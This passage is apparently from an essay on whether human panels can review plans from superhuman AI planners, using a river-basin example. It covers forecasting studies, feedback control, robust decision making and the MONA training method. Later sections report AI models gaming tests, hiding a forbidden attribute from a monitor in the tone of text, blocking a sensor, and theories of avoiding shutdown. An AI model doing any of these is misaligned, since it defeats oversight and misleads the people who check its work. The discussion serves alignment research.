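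The results also show that a panel would struggle to know which model to trust. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models despite doing well on most common tests of ability. Scores on a test of broad knowledge explained only 4 per cent of the variation in the models' foresight, and scores on a test of expert-level reasoning explained 32 per cent. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the study on 26 other projects, the models that had done well tended to do well again, but the correlation was only about 0.54.

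### When human judgement makes a forecast worse

Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's 0.74 alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an augmentation trap, in which using human judgement as a final filter can make a model's forecasts worse when the model is much more accurate than people. However, they only combined finished rankings and did not have people and models work together.

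A calculation shows when averaging does harm. Suppose the model's forecast has a typical error of 1, a person's has a typical error of s, and the errors are independent. The simple average of the two forecasts has a typical error of

√(1 + s²) / 2

This is below 1 only if s is less than √3, or about 1.7. If the person's typical error is 2, the average has an error of about 1.12, which is worse than the model alone. But giving the person's forecast only 20 per cent of the weight reduces the error to about 0.89. The person's forecast still contains useful information, but the equal average gives it too much weight.

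People have improved statistical forecasts in other fields. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues describe a project in which combining human judgement with a statistical model predicted the results of clinical trials for vaccines and treatments better than the model alone. People may add less as models improve, but they may still add something as long as they know things that are missing from the model's data. For example, a member of the river panel may know that two farming districts have stopped speaking to each other and will not share a canal.

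The venture study measured success over a few weeks, and the forecasters could not affect the outcome. Csaszar and colleagues accept that the results may not hold over longer periods, or for decisions that rivals and regulators react to. Most of a ten-year river plan falls into one or both of these categories.

### Forecasting what a plan would change

Most of these tests measure how well a forecaster predicts what will happen. The river panel needs to know what will happen if it approves the plan, and how that differs from what will happen if it doesn't. A forecaster can do excellently on the tests and still mislead the panel about the effects of approving the plan.

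Suppose wet and dry decades are equally common, and authorities can partly predict which is coming, so they raise their levees before 80 per cent of wet decades and 20 per cent of dry ones. The chance of serious flood damage is as follows.

| | Levee raised | Levee not raised |
|---|---|---|
| Wet decade | 30% | 40% |
| Dry decade | 5% | 10% |

Raising the levee reduces the risk of damage in both kinds of decade. But 80 per cent of the decades with raised levees are wet, so damage occurs in 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 per cent of them. Only 20 per cent of the decades without raised levees are wet, so damage occurs in 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 per cent of them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who knows only whether the authority raised the levee would forecast a 25 per cent chance of damage if it did and 16 per cent if it did not. These are *conditional forecasts*, and a panel that treated them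 as advice would decide not to raise the levee.

The panel needs a *causal forecast*, which predicts what would happen if it raised the levee regardless of what kind of decade was coming. The chance of damage would then be 17.5 per cent with a raised levee and 25 per cent without one. To derive the causal forecast from the conditional one, the panel would need to know why authorities raised their levees in the past, and the data may not include those reasons.

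Causal forecasts are also harder to check. If the panel approves the plan, it never sees the decade that would have followed a rejection. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues write that foreign policy analysts cannot watch thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war, so policymakers often guess what would have happened otherwise. The authority can sometimes run an experiment, for instance by drawing lots to decide which 20 of 40 irrigation districts pay a new water price, but it cannot do that with a single dam.

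### Predicting which research ideas work

In AI research, people can try both options and compare them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used such comparisons to test whether AI systems could predict the results of experiments. Given pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its own rules, the systems had to predict which had performed better. This is close to asking what would happen if a research team tried each idea.

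General-purpose models did little better than chance. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9 per cent of the time, even when it could search earlier papers. The test may understate its ability, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas. When Wen and colleagues trained the same model on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, its accuracy rose to 77 per cent on 1,585 new ones. The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5, only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent. High accuracy seems to have required both a capable model and plenty of past outcomes.

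The researchers also recruited 25 experts and compared them with the trained system on 45 harder pairs. The system was right on 29 pairs, while the majority vote of five experts was right on 22, about the same as guessing. The experts who turned out to be best on each topic were right on 27, two fewer than the system. The system's lead over a typical group of experts is large, but it rests on few questions.

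This is good evidence for step (b) of the counterargument. The same model went from nearly useless to better than the experts once it had thousands of past outcomes to learn from. Nobody has records of 6,000 river plans with clear results, so a planner might be excellent at choosing between two pump designs but no better than chance with two water policies.

Wen and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 77 per cent, by training GPT-4.1 to give only the answer. When they trained it to write out its reasoning first, using examples it had generated itself, accuracy stayed near 48 per cent. They suspect that the model's reasoning was too poor to learn from. In this case, a reviewer who wanted to see reasons would have had to accept a much less accurate forecast, though better models may change this.

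### Can the panel use the same models?

Supporters of the five premises can reply that the panel may use AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Barak and Edelman, compare AI systems with people assisted by AI. Such help is already cheap. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch offers one for a few dollars in ten minutes. The developer who won the September cup spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

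Forecasts are also easier to share than most kinds of expertise. According to step (c) of the counterargument, the reviewer can use only what someone can explain in the time available. But if a well-calibrated system gives a 15 per cent chance that the main reservoir will run dry next summer, the panel can act on that number without knowing how the system arrived at it. When the panel has the same data and models as the planner and a long record of similar forecasts to check, as it does for next month's river flows, the tools can remove most of the difference in foresight between them.

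The panel has no such record for forecasts about year eight, and if it uses an AI system, it has to decide whether to trust that tool instead of whether to trust the planner. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that in chess, a person working with an AI system can hardly do better than follow its advice. If the same became true of long-range planning, the tool's advice would in effect determine the panel's votes.

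Csaszar and colleagues think the written analysis their models produced before each choice is an advantage because people can inspect and debate it, unlike an investor's gut feeling. They did not test whether reading the analysis helps anyone spot a wrong forecast. Testing this would be more useful to the river panel than another contest between people and machines.

A tool that resembles the planner may also share its mistakes. In the venture study, most versions of GPT-5 produced very similar rankings, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. This was partly because they were often right about the same projects, but models with similar training may also overlook the same things. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw that the planner missed, and the panel's tool never flags a sound plan. If the tool is different enough from the planner to catch 80 per cent of these flaws, a plan that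 passes the check has about a 5 per cent chance of being flawed. If the tool is nearly a copy of the planner and catches only 10 per cent, the chance is still about 18 per cent.

The problem grows when the planner searches through many plans. Suppose it considers 1,000 equally good plans and forecasts the benefit of each with a random error. It will choose the plan with the highest forecast, which will on average overstate the plan's benefit by about 3.2 times the typical error. If the panel runs the same model on that plan, it will get the same inflated forecast and may take it as confirmation. A model with independent errors would not, on average, overrate the chosen plan relative to the others, even if it were less accurate. To check a plan picked from many, the panel therefore needs a tool whose errors differ from the planner's, and a more powerful copy of the planner may still share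 them.

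## Are plans built on feedback and robustness easier for people to judge?

One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay on chaos argued that a competent planner would avoid plans that depend on unpredictable events. Another observed that people deal with the weather both by forecasting it and by finding ways to handle whatever weather comes. For example, a roof keeps out rain whether or not anyone forecast it.

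The argument's fifth premise is that the river panel can judge plans built on feedback and robustness more easily than plans that depend on a long chain of predictions.

### Controlling a system without forecasting it

Suppose a number measures how far a system is from its target, and the number doubles every day unless someone acts. Each day an operator can add or subtract something, and an unpredictable disturbance of at most 1 in either direction also pushes the system:

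next state = 2 × state + action + disturbance

A broom balanced on a palm behaves roughly like this, because the further it leans, the faster it falls.

If the state starts at zero and the operator does nothing, a disturbance of 1 every day takes it to 1, 3, 7, 15 and eventually 1,023 after ten days. No fixed plan can improve on this worst case, because actions chosen in advance shift the range of possible outcomes but leave it 2,046 wide. A planner that could forecast the disturbances could do better, but to guarantee a state within 1 of the target on day ten, it would have to forecast every disturbance to within about 0.001. For day twenty, it would have to forecast them to within about a millionth.

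Now suppose the operator measures the state every day and follows the rule

action = −2 × state

The action cancels the doubling exactly, so the next state equals the disturbance. The disturbance is never larger than 1, so neither is the state. A reviewer can confirm this by checking one inequality, without forecasting anything. The check is equally easy whether a student or a superhuman planner wrote the rule.

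A third commenter on the essay argued that nobody can control a system beyond their ability to predict it. This is true here only in the weak sense that the operator has to know that the state doubles each day, which amounts to a one-day forecast. That is enough to control the system for as long as the measurements continue. If the measurements stop when the state is 1, the state can reach 2,047 ten days later.

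The rule also tolerates some mistakes. If the gauge is wrong by up to 0.1, the action is wrong by up to 0.2, and the state stays within 1.2 of the target. If the state actually grows 2.2-fold each day, the rule leaves a fifth of yesterday's state uncancelled, and the state stays within 1.25. But if the state triples each day, it can drift one unit further from the target every day.

The operator must also be able to take large enough actions. With actions of up to 2, the rule works when the gauge is exact. With actions of up to 1.9, no rule works against a run of bad disturbances, because the state goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.5 and 4.1, and keeps growing. So the reviewer has several numbers to check, including how quickly anyone can act, since waiting for human approval would also change the result. But the reviewer doesn't have to predict the system's state on any future day.

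### Certificates that a rule works

Most real systems don't let an operator cancel every deviation in one step. For these, engineers often use a *Lyapunov function*, which gives every state of the system a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, much like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If a control rule always lowers this number, the system must move towards the target, and people can know this without tracing the path it takes.

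A gentler rule for the doubling system is action = −1.5 × state, which makes the next state half the present state plus the disturbance. We can use the distance from the target as the Lyapunov function. Tomorrow's distance is at most half of today's plus 1, which is less than today's distance whenever that is more than 2. This one comparison covers every possible sequence of disturbances, so it shows that the system keeps approaching the region within 2 of the target and never leaves once inside. Even from a distance of 100, it comes within 2.1 in ten days.

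A Lyapunov function is a kind of certificate and, like a sudoku solution, is usually harder to find than to check. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) explain in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* that theorems guarantee certain kinds of stable systems have such a function, but generally do not show how to construct it. They train one neural network to choose the actions and another to serve as the Lyapunov function. A checking program then tests whether the function decreases under every disturbance up to a stated size. The program divides the possible states into regions, works out the worst case in each, and subdivides any region where the answer is unclear.

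This is the best support for the fifth premise. The planner can do the difficult search, and the panel can run the checking program. If the program is correct, it will reject any false certificate, even one from a brilliant and dishonest planner.

However, the method works only for small systems so far. Wei and colleagues tested theirs on six, including a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a simplified drone. The computation needed for checking rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe the system. If a program has to divide each quantity's range into 100 intervals, two quantities give 10,000 regions, six give a trillion, and the 30 that might describe a small river basin give 10⁶⁰.

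*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) also reports that exact checks are hard to extend to large systems and deep networks. It uses a faster method that calculates a range certain to contain a network's outputs but possibly wider than necessary. The method may therefore fail to certify a safe rule, but it will not certify an unsafe one.

A certificate also applies only to a model of the system. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) deals with systems whose equations are unknown. Its method estimates the equations from recorded data, assuming that they combine functions from a known list, and then finds and verifies a controller for the estimated equations. If farmers in the river basin later start pumping at night, the proof is still valid for the old equations, but those equations no longer describe the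 river.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Feedback cannot correct every part of a ten-year plan. If the authority builds a levee too low, measuring the river every day will not give it enough time to raise the levee before the flood. For decisions like this, the planner can look for a robust plan.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for this called *robust decision making*. Analysts start with a plan, run a computer model of it under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Planners usually start with a best forecast instead and look for the plan that suits it. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim of robust decision making as to improve decisions rather than predictions.

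Suppose the river panel has to choose between two plans. Plan A expands irrigation quickly, and Plan B expands it less and builds more storage. For each kind of decade, the table shows each plan's net benefit in millions of dollars and its *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the better plan for that kind of decade.

| | Wet decade | Average decade | Dry decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of Plan A | 100 | 20 | −60 |
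| Benefit of Plan B | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Regret of Plan A | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Regret of Plan B | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Plan A's largest regret is 100 and Plan B's is 40, so a panel that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose B. It might still prefer A if it were confident enough of a wet decade. Suppose the panel can rule out an average decade, and let p be the chance of a wet one. Plan A then has the higher average benefit if

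100p − 60(1 − p) > 60p + 40(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 100/140, or about 71 per cent. The panel need only ask whether a wet decade is more likely than that. If its hydrologists put the chance at 40 per cent and the planner puts it at 60, they disagree about the weather but not about the plan. If the planner claims 80 per cent, the panel knows which number to question. A panel that especially wanted to avoid losing money would set the threshold higher.

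Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what people would have to believe to prefer one option to another. Their example is the 2007 debate over whether Congress should renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The researchers varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most for the cost to taxpayers: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. Two government bodies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners. Almost any other assumption about compensation reversed their conclusion. A member of Congress could judge whether that assumption was realistic without understanding the model.

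Their other example resembles the river plan. In 2005, a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. The researchers tested it under 200 sets of assumptions, and in 120 of them the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency had estimated. The plan failed when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, at least 3 per cent less rain soaked into the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

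The researchers then changed the plan so that the agency would compare supply and demand every five years and take further measures if the gap grew too large. This reduced the number of expensive cases to about 30. A larger set of investments at the start eliminated almost all the expensive cases without monitoring, but would have been harder to carry out. The agency chose a compromise plan that combined monitoring with more recycling and storage. This plan failed in 25 cases.

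The most useful result of the 200 simulations for a reviewer is the short description of when the plan fails, which a panel can compare with what it knows about the region. The counts are harder to interpret because the cases cover different assumptions without weighting them by likelihood, so failure in 120 of 200 cases does not mean a 60 per cent chance of failure. The account also comes from the RAND Corporation, the research institute that developed the method, and does not compare the agency with a similar one that planned in the usual way.

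### Who chooses the disturbances and the futures?

These methods replace a hard forecast with a list of things that might go wrong, so the panel has to judge whether the list is complete. In the doubling system, the guarantee depends on no disturbance being larger than 1. If the operator's largest possible action is 2, a single disturbance of 5 moves the state to 5. The state will be at least 7 the next day and will keep growing, whatever the operator does.

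Old records are an uncertain guide to the largest future disturbance. If the panel sets the limit at the worst flood of the past 50 years, the chance of a larger flood in the next ten is about 17 per cent. This assumes that the climate is stable and each year is independent of the others, so the worst flood of the whole 60 years is equally likely to fall in any of them, and the chance that it falls in the last ten is 10 in 60. A changing climate could make the chance much higher.

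The planner may know better than the panel which futures belong on the list, and a dishonest planner could leave out those in which its favourite plan fails. For example, if Plan B depends on a canal that crosses an earthquake fault, the panel has no reason to notice the earthquake risk from a table of wet, average and dry decades. The panel can add futures, but only those it thinks of.

The planner can also change the comparison by adding a plan that nobody would choose. Suppose Plan C brings a benefit of 170 in a wet decade and loses 100 in any other. The best result in a wet decade is now 170, so Plan B's regret there rises from 40 to 110, while Plan A's largest regret is still 100. Plan C's largest regret is 150. A panel that minimises its largest regret would now switch from B to A, although neither plan has changed. The panel can guard against this by comparing the plans in pairs or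 by looking at the benefits directly.

### How long is a feedback plan?

The rule for the doubling system fits on one line, but many feedback plans are much longer. Suppose the authority observes low, normal or high water at each of ten steps, and the plan specifies a different response to every possible history. After ten observations there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories. If the authority acts before each observation, the plan has to specify 29,524 decisions. With monthly observations over ten years, the number of possible histories has 58 digits.

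A fixed plan for the same ten steps contains only ten actions, so it is much easier to read, though it may be a bad plan. The panel can read a feedback plan only if the plan can be shortened, for example by making each action depend on the present water level instead of the whole history. The plan then has at most 30 entries, or three if the response to each level is the same at every step.

The shorter plan may perform worse because it would treat a low reservoir the same way after one dry season as after five, even though five might have emptied the aquifers too. The planner could avoid this loss by using a neural network that takes in the whole history, but like the chess endgame databases, the network would be a feedback plan that nobody on the panel could follow.

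The fifth premise therefore depends on how much performance the authority loses by insisting on rules that people can read. In the doubling system it loses nothing, because no rule can guarantee a smaller deviation than the one-line rule does. There is no general reason to expect the same in a river basin.

Many of the panel's goals also lack anything like a Lyapunov function. Engineers can measure how far a reservoir is from its target level, but people disagree about what a fair division of water would be, and so about whether a given year moved the basin closer to it. Even a perfect certificate would show only that the plan keeps the reservoir near its target level, which could still be a level that destroys the wetlands.

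### How well people check rules

Some researchers argue that people can judge an AI system more easily if its behaviour follows rules stated in formal logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that made claims of this kind and found that none had tested the claims on people other than the authors. They then tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

Each person saw 30 positions in a simple game of capture the flag, along with a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether the rules were impossible to follow or allowed blue to lose. On average, people answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Half the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50 per cent.

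The participants leaned towards approving rules, so they were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Putting the rules into structured English or a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they too tended to be overconfident.

The rules in this test were short, and the opposing players did not move. A river plan would be harder to check, although its reviewers would have more time and better tools. The bias towards approval matters most for the panel, because its main job is to stop bad plans.

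People do better when they can ask questions. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interactive tool to query the behaviour of an AI driver. They mostly understood the answers, though some confused being behind another car with being in front of it, and others ignored constraints they did not understand. This is encouraging, but understanding the answer to your own question is easier than finding a flaw in rules someone else wrote.

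The panel could also judge examples of behaviour instead of rules. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which a person marks sample runs as acceptable or not, and a program discards every candidate rule inconsistent with those marks. For instance, the person might accept a run in which a robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and reject one in which it does both at once. If each answer eliminated half the candidates, 20 answers would reduce a million rules to about one. The published example uses a simulated teacher, so it does not show how often real people would give the wrong answer.

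Reviewers also need help choosing which examples to look at. Robotics researchers often test a control program from hundreds of starting positions, which is too many to watch. With *SPECOLA* (2026), they can write a requirement, such as a limit on how long the robot may freeze, score each run by the margin with which it meets the requirement, and then watch the runs with unusual scores. A river panel could do the same with simulated decades, reading only the few in which the plan came closest to failure.

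### Reviewing a plan before anyone carries it out

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) examines how well experts judge proposals before seeing the results. The proposals were ideas for research on how to prompt language models, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. Reviewers had already scored all of them in an earlier study. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing which ideas came from AI.

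| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones before the projects were carried out, but their scores fell significantly more on every measure afterwards. The finished AI projects scored lower than the human ones, but the difference was not significant when the researchers treated each idea as one data point.

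Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed, or wrote that its value would depend on the experiments. Later reviewers noticed problems that the earlier ones had almost entirely missed, such as high computing costs and a failure to compare the method with obvious alternatives. In six AI projects, the researchers who carried out the ideas replaced human evaluations with automatic ones to save time and money. Excluding these projects did not change the main result.

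The results of this study show that experts can overrate AI proposals in their own field, even when the work takes only three months and people do not react to it. They do not show how reviewers would judge a planner better than themselves, because the AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and its ideas were not superhuman.

Si and colleagues' results suggest one advantage of working in stages, although they did not compare feedback plans with fixed ones. The reviewers changed their minds when they saw what happened, and a panel that approves a river plan one stage at a time would see some results before it approved the rest. This helps only with problems that appear early. The panel could learn little from two years of good harvests about whether the levees could withstand the worst flood of the decade.

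### Do people recognise a robust plan?

A few experiments have examined how people choose between robust plans and plans that depend on a particular future. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty to some as forecasts and to others as scenarios. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

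In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied experts advising American transport agencies on what to build over the next 30 years. At one agency, 27 experts chose between four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was only to set money aside. After a day discussing several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share favouring the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from a day of discussion with colleagues rather than from the scenarios.

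In their other workshops, experts at an ocean port judged 15 investments before and after studying a single scenario. When they changed their minds about an investment, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in that scenario, and 69 per cent were against it if it was wasteful there. A planner that chose which scenario a panel studied could therefore influence the panel's vote without making a false claim. Studying several scenarios should make this harder, but the experts were, on average, no less confident in their judgements afterwards.

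Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, interviewed experts about scenarios written by people and scenarios that computers derived from simulations. The experts found the written ones easier to understand, but the computer-derived ones more useful for comparing options. The panel may therefore have to choose between a description that is easy to understand and one that is more useful for comparing plans.

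These experiments show that people can learn to prefer robust and flexible plans, but not that they can tell a good robust plan from a bad one, which the fifth premise requires. A panel that had learned to like flexibility might approve any plan that looked flexible.

No one seems to have tested the fifth premise directly, but researchers could. They could simulate a river basin, so that they knew how well each plan would perform, and have a strong AI system write feedback plans and fixed plans for it. They would hide serious flaws in half the plans of each kind and ask hydrologists to find them. The sound plans would show whether reviewers were identifying flawed plans or simply rejecting everything. If reviewers caught 50 per cent of the flaws in fixed plans and 65 per cent of those in feedback plans, the researchers would need about 170 reviews of flawed plans of each kind to have a good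 chance of detecting the difference.

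## When does approving a feedback plan leave the reviewer worse off?

When the river panel approves a feedback plan, it has seen only a rule, and the releases in year six will depend on measurements nobody has taken yet. Someone has to take those measurements, apply the rule and decide whether the results are good enough to continue. If the planner does all this, the panel may have less control than it would over a worse plan it could read in full.

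### Waiting for approval

The panel could keep control by making the planner ask before every action, but waiting for approval would let errors build up in the doubling system, where any deviation from the target doubles each day and a disturbance of up to 1 pushes the state in either direction. An operator who acts at once can keep the state within 1 of the target.

Suppose instead that each correction waits d days for approval. The latest d + 1 disturbances are then always too recent for any approved correction to have reached them. The newest has not doubled yet, the one before it has doubled once, and the oldest has doubled d times, so the largest possible deviation is

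1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^d = 2^(d+1) − 1

One day of delay raises the bound from 1 to 3, and five days raise it to 63. The operator also needs much stronger controls, because each disturbance grows before the correction arrives. A five-day delay raises the largest action the operator might need from 2 to 64.

These figures assume that the operator accounts for the delay. Suppose the panel takes a day to approve each action, and the operator then carries out exactly what the original rule prescribed for the previous day's state. With no further disturbances, a deviation of 1 becomes −4 after four days and 16 after eight. The delay makes a stable rule unstable, even though each action was right when the planner proposed it.

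The harm from waiting for approval depends on how long approval takes compared with the problem's doubling time. While a panel deliberates for five days, a problem that doubles every two days grows 5.7-fold, but one that doubles every 60 days grows by only 6 per cent. This is a problem for the argument from shared limits, because when errors double quickly, the planner can foresee little more of a ten-year plan than the panel can, but the panel is also too slow to approve each step.

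The best reply is that the panel should approve the rule and its limits, and leave individual actions to the operator. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that manages computing work in a data centre. Its operators could set safe limits and let the system act freely within them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this works only in fairly well-understood settings, where people know which actions are dangerous.

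For the river, the panel might allow releases of between 20 and 200 cubic metres a second and limit how fast the flow may change. It would also have to limit the total released over time, because a daily release of 1 per cent of a reservoir's capacity looks harmless but empties a full reservoir in 100 days if no water flows in. The panel would have to decide in advance what happens when the plan reaches a limit. Simply stopping the plan is dangerous when deviations grow by themselves, so the operators need a simpler backup rule that they can run without the planner.

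### Measurements the planner can shape

A good rule still fails if its measurements are wrong. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay described how this could happen at a company that uses an AI system to write software. The company could ask the system to explain its choices and then assess the code without running it, or it could run the code, monitor the servers and check users' reports from the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, especially once the system programs better than the people checking it. But if the company trains the system on those first-hour results, the training also rewards hiding errors, altering logs or faking users' reports.

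The company might discover the tampering weeks later and train the system against it. The system could then learn to stop tampering altogether, or only to avoid tampering that people would discover within weeks. In the second case, the company has taught the system to plan further ahead, although the company only wanted short-term work. The commenter's "wild" guess was a 40 per cent chance that this becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the methods of the time.

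Edelman objected that companies would probably notice, because they pay for much of the damage themselves, as they do when an employee hides losses. This is a good reply when the damage appears quickly, but it is weaker for a levee, whose faults may stay hidden until a flood long after the authority has renewed the planner's contract.

If the authority judged a river planner by monthly gauge readings and the number of complaints, the planner could score well without falsifying anything. It could time water releases to produce good readings and recommend an online complaints form that few farmers would finish. The panel might approve both steps as ordinary administrative choices.

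### Training on approval instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a way to remove part of this incentive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers train a system to maximise the total reward over a whole task,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training can therefore reinforce a step that earns nothing itself but makes later rewards easier to get. Studying a problem before trying to solve it is a step of this kind, and so is disabling a sensor.

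Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each step only on

r + a

where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to judge without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn long-term plans, but only if a person expects each step to help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a formal model of incentives, a system trained this way gains nothing by controlling later rewards. It can still gain by influencing the approval.

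The researchers tested MONA in three settings where cheating took more than one step. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

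In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped triggering the monitor but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had encoded the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and for an English applicant with the same figures it warned of very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance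 did not change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

In the third setting, a program had to push one of two blocks into a hole on a simple grid, and a camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. A program trained over a long enough horizon learned to park one block temporarily in front of the camera so that it could score with both, but a program trained with MONA's one-step horizon did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find one that gave good performance without cheating.

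These results support MONA, but the researchers designed the tasks so that cheating would be rewarded, and the two tasks that used language models had only two steps each. In the programming task, they had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had room to improve it. The results don't show how well MONA would work on a plan with hundreds of steps.

MONA also reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a game where its 37th move first looked like a blunder and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it. They present the method as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for current ones. For the river panel, MONA would narrow the review gap by giving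 up plans whose value people cannot see.

The approval also has to stay independent of the results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with outcomes from a fixed copy of the model, the hidden nationality signals returned. Feedback plans depend on results, but operators can use gauge readings to set tomorrow's release without anyone using them to reward the planner. The planner has an incentive to distort the readings when developers also use them to train it, or when the authority uses them to decide whether to keep it.

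David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that MONA does not prevent all bad behaviour, because a system can still seek approval by bad means within a single step. The MONA paper therefore advises developers to use steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. If a panel approves a ten-year plan in one vote, the whole decade is a single step, and MONA would not stop the planner from making a poor plan look good. Dividing the plan into stages would help, but very short stages bring back approval delay.

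A model can know what people want and still learn to do something else. Gemini could already program well before training taught it to write trivial tests. Some philosophers doubt that capable systems would misread their instructions badly enough to be dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and gave sensible moral reasons. That refusal doesn't rule out the kind of failure seen in Gemini. Thorstad is right that no known case comes close to threatening humanity, but a river plan could do serious harm through much smaller failures.

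### Whose options does the plan keep open?

Robust plans usually keep some options open, for example by leaving storage empty or money unspent. A planner could use the same approach against its reviewer by treating a future veto as another disturbance the plan should withstand.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain mathematical sense, most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an AI system can shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these four states. If we ignore the time it takes to reach them, shutting down is best in 6 of these assignments and entering the room in 18. More generally, they proved that if one action's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, the first action is at least as likely to be best under most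 rearrangements of the values.

Turner and colleagues conclude that systems that pursue their goals perfectly would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they would also gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that they offer little argument for the conjecture. An agent may forgo something useful for one goal because getting it would conflict with its other goals. Thorstad would find more money useful, for instance, but would not rob a bank to get it.

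He also questions the counting of states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the system only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either this gives engineers an easy way to make systems harmless, or a sensible system would treat the whole network much like a single shutdown state. In the second case, we can infer little about what the system will do from the number of states. Any real system also acts on its own values, so we can't predict its behaviour from what other arrangements of those values would favour.

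In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as random. He finds that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. When it has three or more to choose from, it is slightly more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. He scores how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. An act with only one possible outcome scores 1, and an act with ten equally likely outcomes scores 0.32. An act with a higher score is more likely to be the best available, and also the worst. The effect can be small. In one example, the agent's chances of choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

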